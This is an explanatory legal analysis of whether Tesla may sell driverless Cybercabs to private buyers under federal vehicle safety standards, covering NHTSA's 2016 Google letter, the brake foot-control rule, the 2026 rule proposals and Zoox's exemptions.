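# Privately Owned Tesla Cybercabs: Federal and Texas Legal Questions

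## The Cybercab, its sale to private buyers and the law that applies

The Tesla Cybercab is a small, two-seat electric car designed to carry people without a human driver. It has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has used it as a self-driving taxi, or robotaxi, in Austin, Texas, since September 2026, and opened orders to private individuals in November 2026. Levin notes in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that these would be the first sales to the public of a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Until now, companies such as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have kept these vehicles and sold only rides.

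Federal and state law both apply to privately sold Cybercabs. Federal law governs what kinds of vehicle a manufacturer may sell in the United States. State law governs registration, traffic, insurance and, for the most part, who compensates the victim of a crash.

### From robotaxi to private car

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with the Model Y, which has normal controls. Paid rides in the Cybercab began there on September 3, 2026, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. For some weeks afterwards, nobody outside the company could get a Cybercab of their own. On October 21, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors that the company was "trying to get to customers by the end of this year", according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Moravy added that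 every Cybercab then being built was going into Tesla's own fleet. On the same call, Musk said that the Cybercab would mainly be a transport service and that people would want to own Tesla's other models instead.

On Friday, November 13, Tesla offered the Cybercab to private buyers by invitation only. Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026) gives the price as $29,990, plus $299 a month for what Tesla calls an Autonomy Subscription, with the first month included. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, reports that deliveries are to begin in Austin in December.

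A Cybercab cannot be used on public roads without its subscription, whereas an owner who cancels the $99-a-month driving software on another Tesla can still drive the car manually. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* puts the cost over five years at about $47,600 before taxes, charging and insurance. The purchase terms also prohibit owners from using the car for paid work, and Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, warns that owners may have little control over how they use it.

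Some of the coverage described the Cybercab as already "on sale", which conflates an order, a sale and a delivery. Tesla has taken orders. Malik reported in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* (2026) that Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer, placed one in November for delivery in December. But a deposit only holds a place, and TechSpot notes that Tesla does not guarantee the December date. The company has not disclosed how it chooses buyers or how many cars it will sell them.

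At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027. He also said that Tesla had not finished the software an individual owner would need, and expected it in "like a week or two", Levin reports. No report of a delivery to a private buyer had appeared by December 4.

### What "self-driving" means here

The vocabulary for automated cars comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional body of engineers. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who performs the driving task, which means steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment while watching the surroundings and responding to them. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform that whole task while engaged, so the term covers only Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers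 and controls speed, but a person is still driving because they must watch the road and correct mistakes.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who responds if the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person, with the software steering and controlling speed | The person, at any moment | Limited conditions |
| 3 | The system | A person, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
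| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a competent human could drive |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software on its other cars, is a Level 2 system, so it depends on someone in the driver's seat who can brake or steer. A Level 3 system gives that person more freedom to look away but still needs someone to take over on request. Neither can work in a Cybercab, because the occupant has no controls to take over with. The system has to handle its own failures, so the design only makes sense at Level 4 or above.

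The lack of a steering wheel means the software has to do the driving, but it isn't evidence that the software drives well. Manufacturers assign SAE levels to their own systems. SAE does not test cars, and the levels are not government ratings. The classification still has legal effects. Texas, for example, defines an "automated motor vehicle" as one with an automated driving system capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation.

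Level 4 and Level 5 systems differ in their operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. These conditions can include particular roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. The Cybercab's most visible limit is geographical. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that it would drive unsupervised in the same places as the robotaxi service. In mid-November Tesla listed eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Potter adds that the zones may cover only part of each city and that Tesla may change them. The car will therefore not drive its owner to an office a mile outside the zone.

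In December, Musk was asked why the service did not cover a larger area. He said Tesla first had to confirm that the car could handle especially dangerous intersections and complicated railroad crossings, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC coverage. In SAE's terms, Musk was describing how a company expands an operational design domain.

When a trip cannot safely continue, for example because a sensor fails or a flood closes the road ahead, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, though either can meet the definition. A Level 3 system may leave this task to a person, but a Level 4 system must perform it itself.

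A Cybercab that has stopped safely still has to get moving again, and Musk gave this difficulty as the reason for slow sales. The driver of an ordinary car could back out of a blocked alley, but when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff drive it by remote control. Musk thought it too dangerous to give everyone on the internet that power. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla is writing separate tools that would let owners free their own cars, presumably the unfinished software that Musk mentioned at the same meeting. A robotaxi fleet does not need these tools because the company that owns the cars also employs the people who rescue them.

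### Who regulates what

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now chapter 301 of title 49 of the United States Code, gave the federal government authority over vehicle design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) administers the act. It writes the Federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), which set rules for equipment and performance, including brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection. It can also order a recall for a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard. None of the standards in force sets a driving test for an automated driving system, so if a car met them all but drove badly, NHTSA would have to rely on its power over defects.

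States regulate most of a vehicle's use after it is built. They title and register it, write the traffic code, license human drivers and set the minimum insurance. Where a federal standard is in effect, section 30103(b) bars a state from imposing a different one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Texas could not, for example, require its own design of brake control for new cars. The state can still set the terms on which driverless cars use its roads, and it has done so in a statute that treats commercial service differently from private use.

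Injury claims mostly arise under state law, usually for negligence or a defective product, and state courts hear most of them. Federal courts hear some, usually because the parties come from different states, but in those cases they apply state law. Tesla is a Texas company, so a Texan's lawsuit against it over a crash in Austin would ordinarily stay in a Texas state court.

Meeting the federal standards does not defeat such a case, because under section 30103(e) compliance does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law judges make through their decisions. The standards can still bar some claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a lap belt to proceed because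 it found that the choice in that standard served no comparable federal purpose.

### Self-certification and the ban on sale

In the European Union, a public authority has to approve most new car models before they go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the government checks afterwards.

NHTSA first publishes each standard, usually with the test procedure its own laboratories will follow. The manufacturer then works out which standards apply to its vehicle. This is routine for an ordinary sedan, but it may be the hardest step for a car without pedals, because a rule about a control can be read either as requiring that control or as applying only to cars that have one. Next, the manufacturer determines that the vehicle complies with every applicable standard. It can rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of running NHTSA's tests,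 as long as it exercises reasonable care. It then attaches a permanent label to each vehicle certifying compliance, and may start selling without first sending NHTSA its test results or waiting for a response.

NHTSA checks compliance after the manufacturer has certified a vehicle. The agency buys and tests some new vehicles, and it can demand the records behind a certification, as it is now doing with the Cybercab. If a vehicle does not comply, the manufacturer must ordinarily notify owners and provide a free repair, a replacement or a refund. It may also face civil penalties.

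TechSpot correctly notes that Tesla is starting private sales before federal regulators have decided whether the car can legally be on public roads. Nearly all new American cars go on sale before any such decision. The Cybercab is unusual because NHTSA has openly questioned the basis of its certification while Tesla is still preparing the first deliveries to the public. The inquiry does not by itself suspend the certification or stop the sales.

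Section 30115 of the Act requires the manufacturer to certify that the vehicle complies with the applicable standards. It also forbids anyone to issue a certificate that the person, exercising reasonable care, has reason to know is false or misleading in a material respect. Under section 30112, subject to listed exceptions, no person may manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale, import, or introduce into interstate commerce a new vehicle unless it complies with the applicable standards and carries a certification. Compliance and certification are separate conditions, so a certification label on a noncompliant car does not make its sale lawful.

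Section 30112 applies to offers for sale, so Tesla's exposure under it probably began no later than November 13, even if no private buyer has received a car yet.

Neither section distinguishes between cars in a company's fleet and cars sold to private buyers. Tesla does not sell the cars it keeps as robotaxis, but the ban also covers introducing a vehicle into interstate commerce, which NHTSA takes to include putting it on public roads. The agency opened its inquiry when the only Cybercabs carrying passengers belonged to Tesla. But since 2015, one exception has allowed an established manufacturer to run uncertified vehicles solely for testing or evaluation if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. Paid rides for the public fit that description poorly, and Tesla certified the car instead of relying on the exception.

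The private offer therefore did not create the federal problem, which depends on whether Tesla's certification is sound. A sound certification allows Tesla to sell Cybercabs to private buyers as well as run them as taxis. If the certification is wrong, the cars already carrying passengers violate federal law, as would any that Tesla delivers in December.

However, Tesla would be in breach, not the dentist. Section 30112 stops applying once someone has bought the vehicle in good faith for a purpose other than resale, so an owner who rides in a noncompliant Cybercab, or later sells it second-hand, does not violate it. Texas law determines whether that owner may use the car on a Texas street, though in practice Tesla can also prevent its use by switching off the self-driving system.

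A person who orders a Cybercab in Austin therefore faces three questions: whether Tesla may sell it under federal standards that regulators wrote with a human driver in mind, whether the owner may use it under Texas law and Tesla's contract, and who pays if it hits someone.

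## Google's 2016 request and the rule that brakes need a foot control

Google raised the federal question with NHTSA in November 2015, eleven years before Tesla offered the Cybercab to private buyers. Google had built a small two-seat prototype and wanted to produce a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. It argued that these controls could make the car more dangerous, because a passenger might use them to override a sound decision by the computer. Chris Urmson, who led the project, asked how such a car could meet standards that constantly refer to a "driver".

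NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on February 4, 2016. NHTSA (2016) agreed that a computer could be the driver but found that Google's car would still not comply with the brake standard. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) described the reply as the most comprehensive account the agency had yet given of the legal obstacles.

The letter was an interpretation, a statement of how the agency reads an existing rule. An interpretation can clarify a vague term but cannot change a clearly worded rule. NHTSA limited this one to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to revoke it, so it does not permit Tesla to sell anything. A court would not have to follow it either, because since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), federal judges defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only where the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. But the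 letter's reasoning is based on the wording of the standards, and the provisions that were the biggest obstacles for Google are still in force.

### The computer as driver

NHTSA's regulations define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system." Nobody in Google's car could fit that definition, so Google proposed several ways around it. NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car, so that provisions mentioning a driver would not apply. It could treat the driving system as the driver. Or, for some provisions, it could count whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not drive the car.

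NHTSA chose to treat the driving system as the driver. Hemmersbaugh reasoned that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The agency would not treat the person in the left seat as the driver, because that person could not steer. It also declined to drop every provision that mentioned a driver, though Google could still try to show that particular ones served no purpose in its car.

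This choice resolved some provisions immediately. Standard 207 requires each vehicle to have a seat for the driver, which a computer does not need. Several crash standards use the driver's side of the car as a reference point for measurements, and NHTSA let Google use the left side. Standard 114, on theft and rollaway, requires "the service brake to be depressed" before the transmission can leave park. NHTSA agreed that this wording does not require a human foot, but it wanted to know more about how the system would apply the brake.

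Insurance Journal reported that Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called the ruling on the driver significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards. Identifying the driver established only whose actions to look at, so Google still had to show that its car did what each standard required.

### Why the brake standard defeated the request

Standard 135 covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles. Paragraph S5.3.1 says that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes slow the car in ordinary driving. The same paragraph allows either a hand or a foot control for the parking brake. Google planned to provide neither control, and asked NHTSA to find that these requirements did not apply because the driving system would do all the braking.

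NHTSA again accepted that the system was the driver, and it understood Google's claim that the car could stop as well as the standard requires. But in the agency's view, a computer's ability to pass the braking tests did not exempt the car from the plain language of S5.3.1, which requires a foot control. The car had none, so it would not comply. Only a rulemaking, the formal process for amending a regulation, could change the requirement.

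The chief counsel suggested that Google ask for an exemption in the meantime, as Zoox later did, and in a footnote invited the company to reconsider its belief that nobody would ever need a pedal. Google's project became Waymo, which retired the two-seat prototype in 2017 and put its driving system into minivans with steering wheels and pedals.

The sentence requiring a foot control remained in the rule after the prototype was gone. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) quoted it unchanged in June 2026 and predicted that NHTSA would propose to amend it.

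### Applying the standards to a car without controls

A car without controls can stand in one of three positions under any given provision:

- **It meets the requirement.** Standard 135 requires some way of telling when the brake linings have worn down. One permitted method is a visual check from outside or underneath the car, which has nothing to do with who drives.
- **The requirement does not apply by its own terms.** Standard 102 requires a display of gear positions if the transmission has a park position. That condition is not met in a car whose transmission has no such position.
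- **It violates the requirement.** The foot-control rule is the clearest example.

Only a violation makes the sale unlawful under section 30112, but one is enough.

For many other provisions, NHTSA accepted the driving system as the driver but said it had no way to test compliance, such as whether a warning light was "visible" to a computer. It therefore refused to call the car compliant. That refusal does not establish a violation. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the Safety Act requires NHTSA to state its standards in objective terms. In *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), a federal appeals court overturned a recall order concerning seat-belt anchorages because NHTSA had not given Chrysler fair notice of how to set up the test. A manufacturer could make a similar argument about a rule that NHTSA itself had called untestable. The case would help less if the rule's wording were clear.

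Standard 101, which covers controls and displays, requires the controls on its list to be "operable by" a belted driver. NHTSA agreed that the driving system could operate them, but had no test for this. The standard covers vehicles "fitted with" a listed control, so it does not apply to a horn button or wiper switch that the manufacturer leaves out, unless another standard requires that control.

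Warning lights, which the standards call telltales, are harder to leave out. Other standards require several of them, including one for brake faults, and Standard 101 requires them to be visible to the driver. NHTSA allowed Google to put them in view of the left front seat voluntarily. In a two-seat car, a central screen could show them to both occupants while the driving system received the same information electronically. That would serve the safety purpose whether the driver is an occupant or the driving system, though NHTSA still had no test for what information the computer receives.

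**Turn signals (Standard 108).** Standard 108 requires a turn signal unit to cancel the signal automatically when the steering wheel turns back, and to have a "manually operated control" for canceling it. Google's signal canceled itself based on the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the front wheels. The steering wheel moves the same rack in an ordinary car, and NHTSA thought Google's design did what the rule intended. NHTSA also agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

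Google still lost, because its car had no manual control for canceling the signal. A manufacturer could fix that by adding a button. The headlamp rule is harder to satisfy because the switch between high and low beams must work by a simple movement of "the driver's hand or foot", and once the computer is the driver, a passenger's hand is not the driver's. Even with a switch on the dashboard, the car therefore violates the rule's wording unless NHTSA or a court reads "driver" differently for this one provision.

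**Mirrors and rear visibility (111).** Standard 111 requires mirrors and specifies what the driver must be able to see in them. Google argued that sensors could give the driving system at least as much information. NHTSA agreed that the information could go to the system, but again it had no test for compliance. The existing procedure is based on the position of the driver's eyes, which a computer doesn't have. The backup camera rule has the same problem.

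The Cybercab has no outside mirrors, according to 凤凰网, so it probably violates Standard 111. This is less certain than the brake violation because so much of the mirror rule depends on a human line of sight. The car's cameras may well cover more than mirrors would, but they are not mirrors. In 2014 Tesla joined a carmakers' association in petitioning NHTSA to let cameras replace mirrors, which suggests Tesla then thought the standard needed amending. That petition was about cars with human drivers, so it is not an admission about driverless ones.

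A car without a brake pedal violates S5.3.1 of Standard No. 135 if that paragraph applies to the car. An emergency-stop button would not meet the foot-control requirement, because a passenger would press it by hand. A button might be enough for the parking brake, which may have a hand control.

NHTSA is now questioning Tesla about how the Cybercab can meet these standards.

### Can a rule written for a human driver apply to a car without one?

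A lawyer defending a car without pedals would start with the purpose of the brake rule, which requires a foot control so that a human driver can brake quickly and hard with both hands on the wheel. Separate limits on stopping distance ensure that the brakes work. If nobody in the car can drive, the pedal protects no one, and a passenger might press it by accident. NHTSA conceded much of this in 2022 when it called manual controls "logically unnecessary" in vehicles that only an automated system will drive, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA* (2022).

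The lawyer could then use the Google letter's own reasoning to dispute its conclusion. The rule about the driver's seat covers "each vehicle", so it looks as absolute as the rule about the foot control, yet NHTSA found that Google's car did not need the seat. If a manufacturer may leave out the seat because no human will drive, it is hard to see why the pedal must stay. The lawyer could also argue that the term "foot control" assumes a driver with feet, so the rule has nothing to regulate in a car without one.

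Standard 207 requires a seat "for the driver", so whether a car complies depends on who the driver is. The sentence requiring a foot control doesn't mention a driver, so a car without one doesn't comply even if a computer counts as the driver.

Standard 135 also applies to passenger cars as a class, with no exception for cars that drive themselves. NHTSA could have made S5.3.1 conditional, as it did with the gear display rule, but it didn't. A rule's purpose can help a court choose between two plausible readings of a phrase, but it is much less help when only one reading is plausible.

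In June 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced a proposed change that would "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals" in cars that only an automated system drives. This also suggests that the existing rule applies to these cars, since otherwise there would be no mandate to eliminate. The proposal doesn't prove what the existing text means, however, because agencies sometimes amend a rule only to remove doubt.

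The inapplicability argument is correct for controls that standard 101 regulates only when a manufacturer installs them, and it is defensible for the mirrors. It would probably fail for the brakes, because a court would have to add an exception that NHTSA did not write.

### What the 2022 rule changed

In March 2022, six years after the letter, NHTSA amended some of its safety standards to account for cars without controls. Federal standards fall broadly into two families. Crashworthiness standards protect people during a crash, for example through seat belts, airbags and strong roofs. Crash-avoidance standards, which include the rules on brakes, lamps and mirrors, are meant to prevent the crash. The 2022 rule dealt with crashworthiness. It amended 13 standards, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

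The old crash standards were written for vehicles with a steering wheel, a steering column and a driver's seat. The driver's airbag is usually inside the steering wheel, so a car without the wheel needs another place for it. Under the 2022 rule, the left front seat of a car without controls needs the same protection as the right front seat. These are the Cybercab's only two seats. Carrier Management (2022) reported that NHTSA expected manufacturers to save a little money by leaving out steering wheels and to spend some of it on equipment for the left seat.

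The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", essentially as controls that let an occupant steer the vehicle or change its speed. With this definition, NHTSA could write an exception for vehicles without such controls instead of arguing about who the driver was. Sidley calls the definition the linchpin of the amendments that followed.

The 2022 rule did not change the crash-avoidance standards, including the foot-control rule. CleanTechnica reported in its headline that self-driving vehicles no longer needed human controls, but that was true only of the standards the rule amended. The month before, General Motors and its self-driving unit, Cruise, had asked NHTSA for permission to deploy a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. GM ended work on that vehicle, the Origin, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty about the missing controls, according to Transport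 Topics (2026).

### The 2026 proposals

NHTSA turned to the crash-avoidance standards in 2026. It could draw on a four-volume study of how to adapt them, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had completed in December 2025, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In January, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged that many standards specified hardware and tests suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s.

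The Department of Transportation's July 7 agenda lists eight rulemakings that would adapt ten standards to automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). None had produced a final rule by December 3.

| Standard | What would change for cars without manual controls | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | No gear-position display | Proposed March 16 |
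| 103 and 104, windshield | No defrosting or wiping systems designed for a driver's view | Proposed in March; comments closed April 15 |
| 110, tire placard | A placard location that does not depend on a driver's side | Proposed April 1 |
| 135, brakes | No foot or hand controls for the brakes | Proposed June 26; comments closed August 26 |
| 108, lamps | Fewer manual lighting controls | Announced October 23; comments closed November 25 |
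| 111, rear visibility | A test of whether the car detects objects behind it | On the agenda; no proposal yet |
| 126, stability control | Requirements that do not assume a steering wheel | On the agenda; no proposal yet |
| 201 and 208, occupant protection | Changes to the sun visor requirement | On the agenda; no proposal yet |

Standard 101, on controls and displays, is not among the ten, but NHTSA (2026) has separately announced that it intends to update it.

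The brake proposal would have given Google almost exactly what it requested. The foot-control rule would apply only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. In other vehicles, equipment on board would have to work the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on braking commands from outside the car. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that tests of cars without a brake pedal would measure stopping distance from when the driving system sends the electronic command to brake, rather than from when someone applies force to the pedal, as in cars that have one. The maximum distances would stay the same.

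The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because any occupant might need to know about a fault. NHTSA also asked whether a message in an app might work better. The proposal would no longer require parking brakes to work by friction, but they would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, using only mechanical means to stay engaged.

The proposal would not decide whether a passenger must have a way to tell the car to stop. NHTSA expressly takes no position on that in a footnote Sidley found, and the agency plans to rely on its power over safety defects for now. The amended standard also would not test whether the system brakes at the right moment, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road. NHTSA is developing separate tests of driving ability, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the agency has run pilot trials at intersections with several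 companies, but this work has not yet led to a proposed standard.

Comments on the brake proposal were originally due on July 27. NHTSA (2026) extended the period to August 26 at the request of Varnum, a law firm. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, dated its comments that day.

Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the lighting proposal, issued in October, would remove manual controls that a driverless car does not need. It would also let manufacturers fit blue-green lamps that show when nobody is expected to watch the road. Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would be optional. Carter (2026) suggests favoritism in the headline *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. The amendments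 would help Tesla, but Google asked for much the same relief in 2016.

凤凰网 reported on December 3 that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, had recently said the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on final rules and would issue them soon. Morrison gave no date. Even a prompt final rule on brakes would not solve the Cybercab's mirror problem, because NHTSA has not yet proposed changing standard 111.

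### Why the old standards still bind, and what a new rule would do for cars already sold

A proposed rule has no legal force. NHTSA must consider the comments and may then adopt the proposal, change it or abandon it. On the day it published the brake proposal, it withdrew another plan for automated vehicles from the last days of the Biden administration. Sidley advises manufacturers that the existing brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect. That advice fits NHTSA's statement that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once the updates are complete, which implies that some vehicles need them now.

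Even after NHTSA issues a final rule, the Safety Act requires at least 180 days before the new standard takes effect, unless NHTSA finds good cause for a different date. In its windshield proposal, NHTSA (2026) planned to apply the change to vehicles manufactured 180 days after publication of the final rule. On that timetable, a brake rule published in December 2026 would take effect in June 2027. NHTSA could argue for a shorter delay because manufacturers need no time to prepare for a rule that lets them leave out a pedal.

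If a Cybercab violated standard 135 when Tesla built it in 2026, an amendment in 2027 would not automatically make it compliant. Manufacturers must certify that a vehicle meets the standards in effect on its date of manufacture, as NHTSA reminded Google. Storing the car until the amendment took effect would not change that date.

NHTSA probably could not make the amendment retroactive on its own authority. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs express permission from Congress to issue retroactive rules, and the Safety Act's general power to set standards contains no such permission.

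The amendment could still make the old violation much less costly. NHTSA can choose whether to seek a penalty, and the amount depends partly on the gravity of the violation. The agency would find it awkward to call the missing pedal a grave violation after deciding that new cars did not need one. Tesla could also petition NHTSA under sections 30118 and 30120 to find the noncompliance "inconsequential" to safety. If the agency agreed, Tesla would not have to notify owners or provide a remedy, and a buyer could keep the car as it was. The cars would still be noncompliant, however, so Tesla could not lawfully sell any it had left in stock.

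## Zoox and the exemption route

A manufacturer may sell a new car that doesn't meet a federal standard if NHTSA exempts the car first. In July 2026, Zoox became the first company to obtain such an exemption to run a commercial service using a passenger car without human controls. Four years earlier, Zoox had said, as Tesla does now, that its car needed no exemption because it already complied.

### Zoox certifies its own car

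Zoox, founded in 2014 and owned by Amazon, builds an electric vehicle with two rows of seats facing each other. The vehicle can travel in either direction and has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified the vehicle as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA (2025) later called the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a vehicle when it could have sought an exemption.

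Public images and descriptions of the vehicle made NHTSA doubt the certification. On September 6, 2022, it sent Zoox a special order, a compulsory demand for information. Zoox replied two months later. On March 3, 2023, NHTSA opened an audit query, the same kind of inquiry it has since opened into the Cybercab. Its staff inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 gave Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances".

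NHTSA described the Zoox vehicles' noncompliance only as "apparent". It can formally decide that a vehicle is noncompliant and order a recall, but its closing summary mentions neither step. Zoox kept its vehicles on public roads in the meantime.

After talks with NHTSA, Zoox asked for an exemption in June 2025 without conceding that the agency's reading of the federal safety standards was correct. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified its vehicles in good faith, on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged that NHTSA read them to require certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors even in a car no human drives. Zoox suggested that NHTSA could resolve any ambiguity by issuing an interpretation, but said the agency would accept only an exemption.

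That account comes from Zoox, which was under investigation but had no reason to overstate the case against itself. The account indicates that in 2025 NHTSA still held the view of brake controls that it had applied to Google's car in 2016.

### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

Zoox made its request under section 30114 of the Safety Act, which lets NHTSA lift the ban on noncompliant vehicles on terms it considers necessary for "research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, or display". NHTSA had long reserved these exemptions for imports, and between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles. In April 2025 its chief counsel explained that the section also covered American-built vehicles. Zoox applied on June 5, and NHTSA granted the exemption sixty days later, on August 4. NHTSA described it as the first demonstration exemption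 for American-built automated vehicles.

NHTSA's exemption letter (2025) contains 28 conditions. Zoox could not sell a vehicle or transfer possession of it except on terms NHTSA had authorized, and it could not earn revenue from fares. The vehicles could drive only on listed roads in San Francisco, Foster City and the Las Vegas area, and not in heavy rain or fog. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to stop each vehicle. Zoox had to report crashes within one business day and less serious events monthly, including any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. It also had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable standards.

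The letter gave Zoox one year, after which it would have to export the vehicles, destroy them or certify that it would keep them off public roads.

NHTSA closed its 29-month inquiry on the day it granted the exemption. The exemption covered all 64 vehicles in the inquiry except some 2023 models that Zoox had already withdrawn from public roads.

### How a general exemption works

Zoox needed a different exemption to charge fares, and it applied for one on August 22, 2025. Section 30113 lets NHTSA temporarily exempt vehicles from particular standards. Part 555 of title 49 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, sets out the procedure.

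Only a manufacturer may apply, so a would-be owner cannot. The manufacturer must name each standard, or part of a standard, from which it wants relief, explain why an exemption would serve the public interest, and rely on one of four grounds:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
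3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as vehicles without an exemption.

Tesla used the hardship ground in 2008, when NHTSA exempted its first car, the Roadster, from the advanced airbag requirements. Tesla is now far too big to qualify, because hardship exemptions are limited to manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year of production. An electric car could qualify under the low-emission ground, which has the loosest safety test, but that ground covers "development or field evaluation," which does not fit well with selling finished cars to the public. Zoox used the overall safety ground, and Tesla would probably have to do the same.

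On that ground, the applicant compares whole vehicles, so a strength in one area can offset a missing part in another. It describes how its vehicle departs from the standards and what safety features the vehicle has beyond those required. It submits any test results, including those showing that the vehicle fails a standard, and must show that compliance would prevent it from selling the vehicle. Anyone who knowingly submits false information faces criminal penalties.

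NHTSA then publishes the application and invites comments, but it holds no formal hearing. The Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) opened the application to comment in March 2026, more than six months after Zoox filed it. The comment period lasted 30 days, and the public submitted 120 comments. Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of the application confidential, so the public saw redacted versions.

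Before granting an exemption, NHTSA must find that the applicant has established the ground it claims and that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. It must publish its reasons and may attach any terms it considers appropriate. An exemption granted for hardship lasts at most three years, and one granted on any other ground lasts at most two. If the manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days before the end date, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. Each exempted vehicle must carry a permanent label identifying the standards it does not have to meet.

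On the three grounds other than hardship, NHTSA may exempt at most 2,500 vehicles "to be sold" in the United States within any 12 months.

| | General exemption (section 30113) | Demonstration exemption (section 30114) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any use, if the applicant establishes one of four grounds | Research, demonstrations and the other listed purposes |
| Safety finding | Depends on the ground; equal overall safety for Zoox | None in the statute |
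| Public comment | Required | Not required |
| Number of vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months, except for hardship | No statutory limit; Zoox's covered only listed vehicles |
| Duration | Two years, or three for hardship; renewable | No statutory limit; one year for Zoox |
| Vehicles already built when it ends | Ordinarily stay in use | Zoox had to export or destroy them, or keep them off public roads |

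### What NHTSA granted in July 2026

The grant took effect on July 31, 2026, four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire, and runs to July 31, 2028. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards: 103 and 104 on windshields, 108 on lamps, 111 on rear visibility, 135 on brakes, 201 and 208 on protecting occupants in a crash, and 205 on window glass. Standard 101, on controls and displays, is not among them, which suggests that neither NHTSA nor Zoox thought the vehicle needed an exemption from it.

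Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, the most the law allows, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built on or after an exemption's effective date, which would have excluded Zoox's existing fleet of 105 vehicles, but NHTSA removed that restriction in an interim rule announced alongside the grant. If Tesla applied now, NHTSA could therefore exempt Cybercabs that Tesla has already built, though an exemption granted in 2027 would not obviously excuse having put them on the road in 2026.

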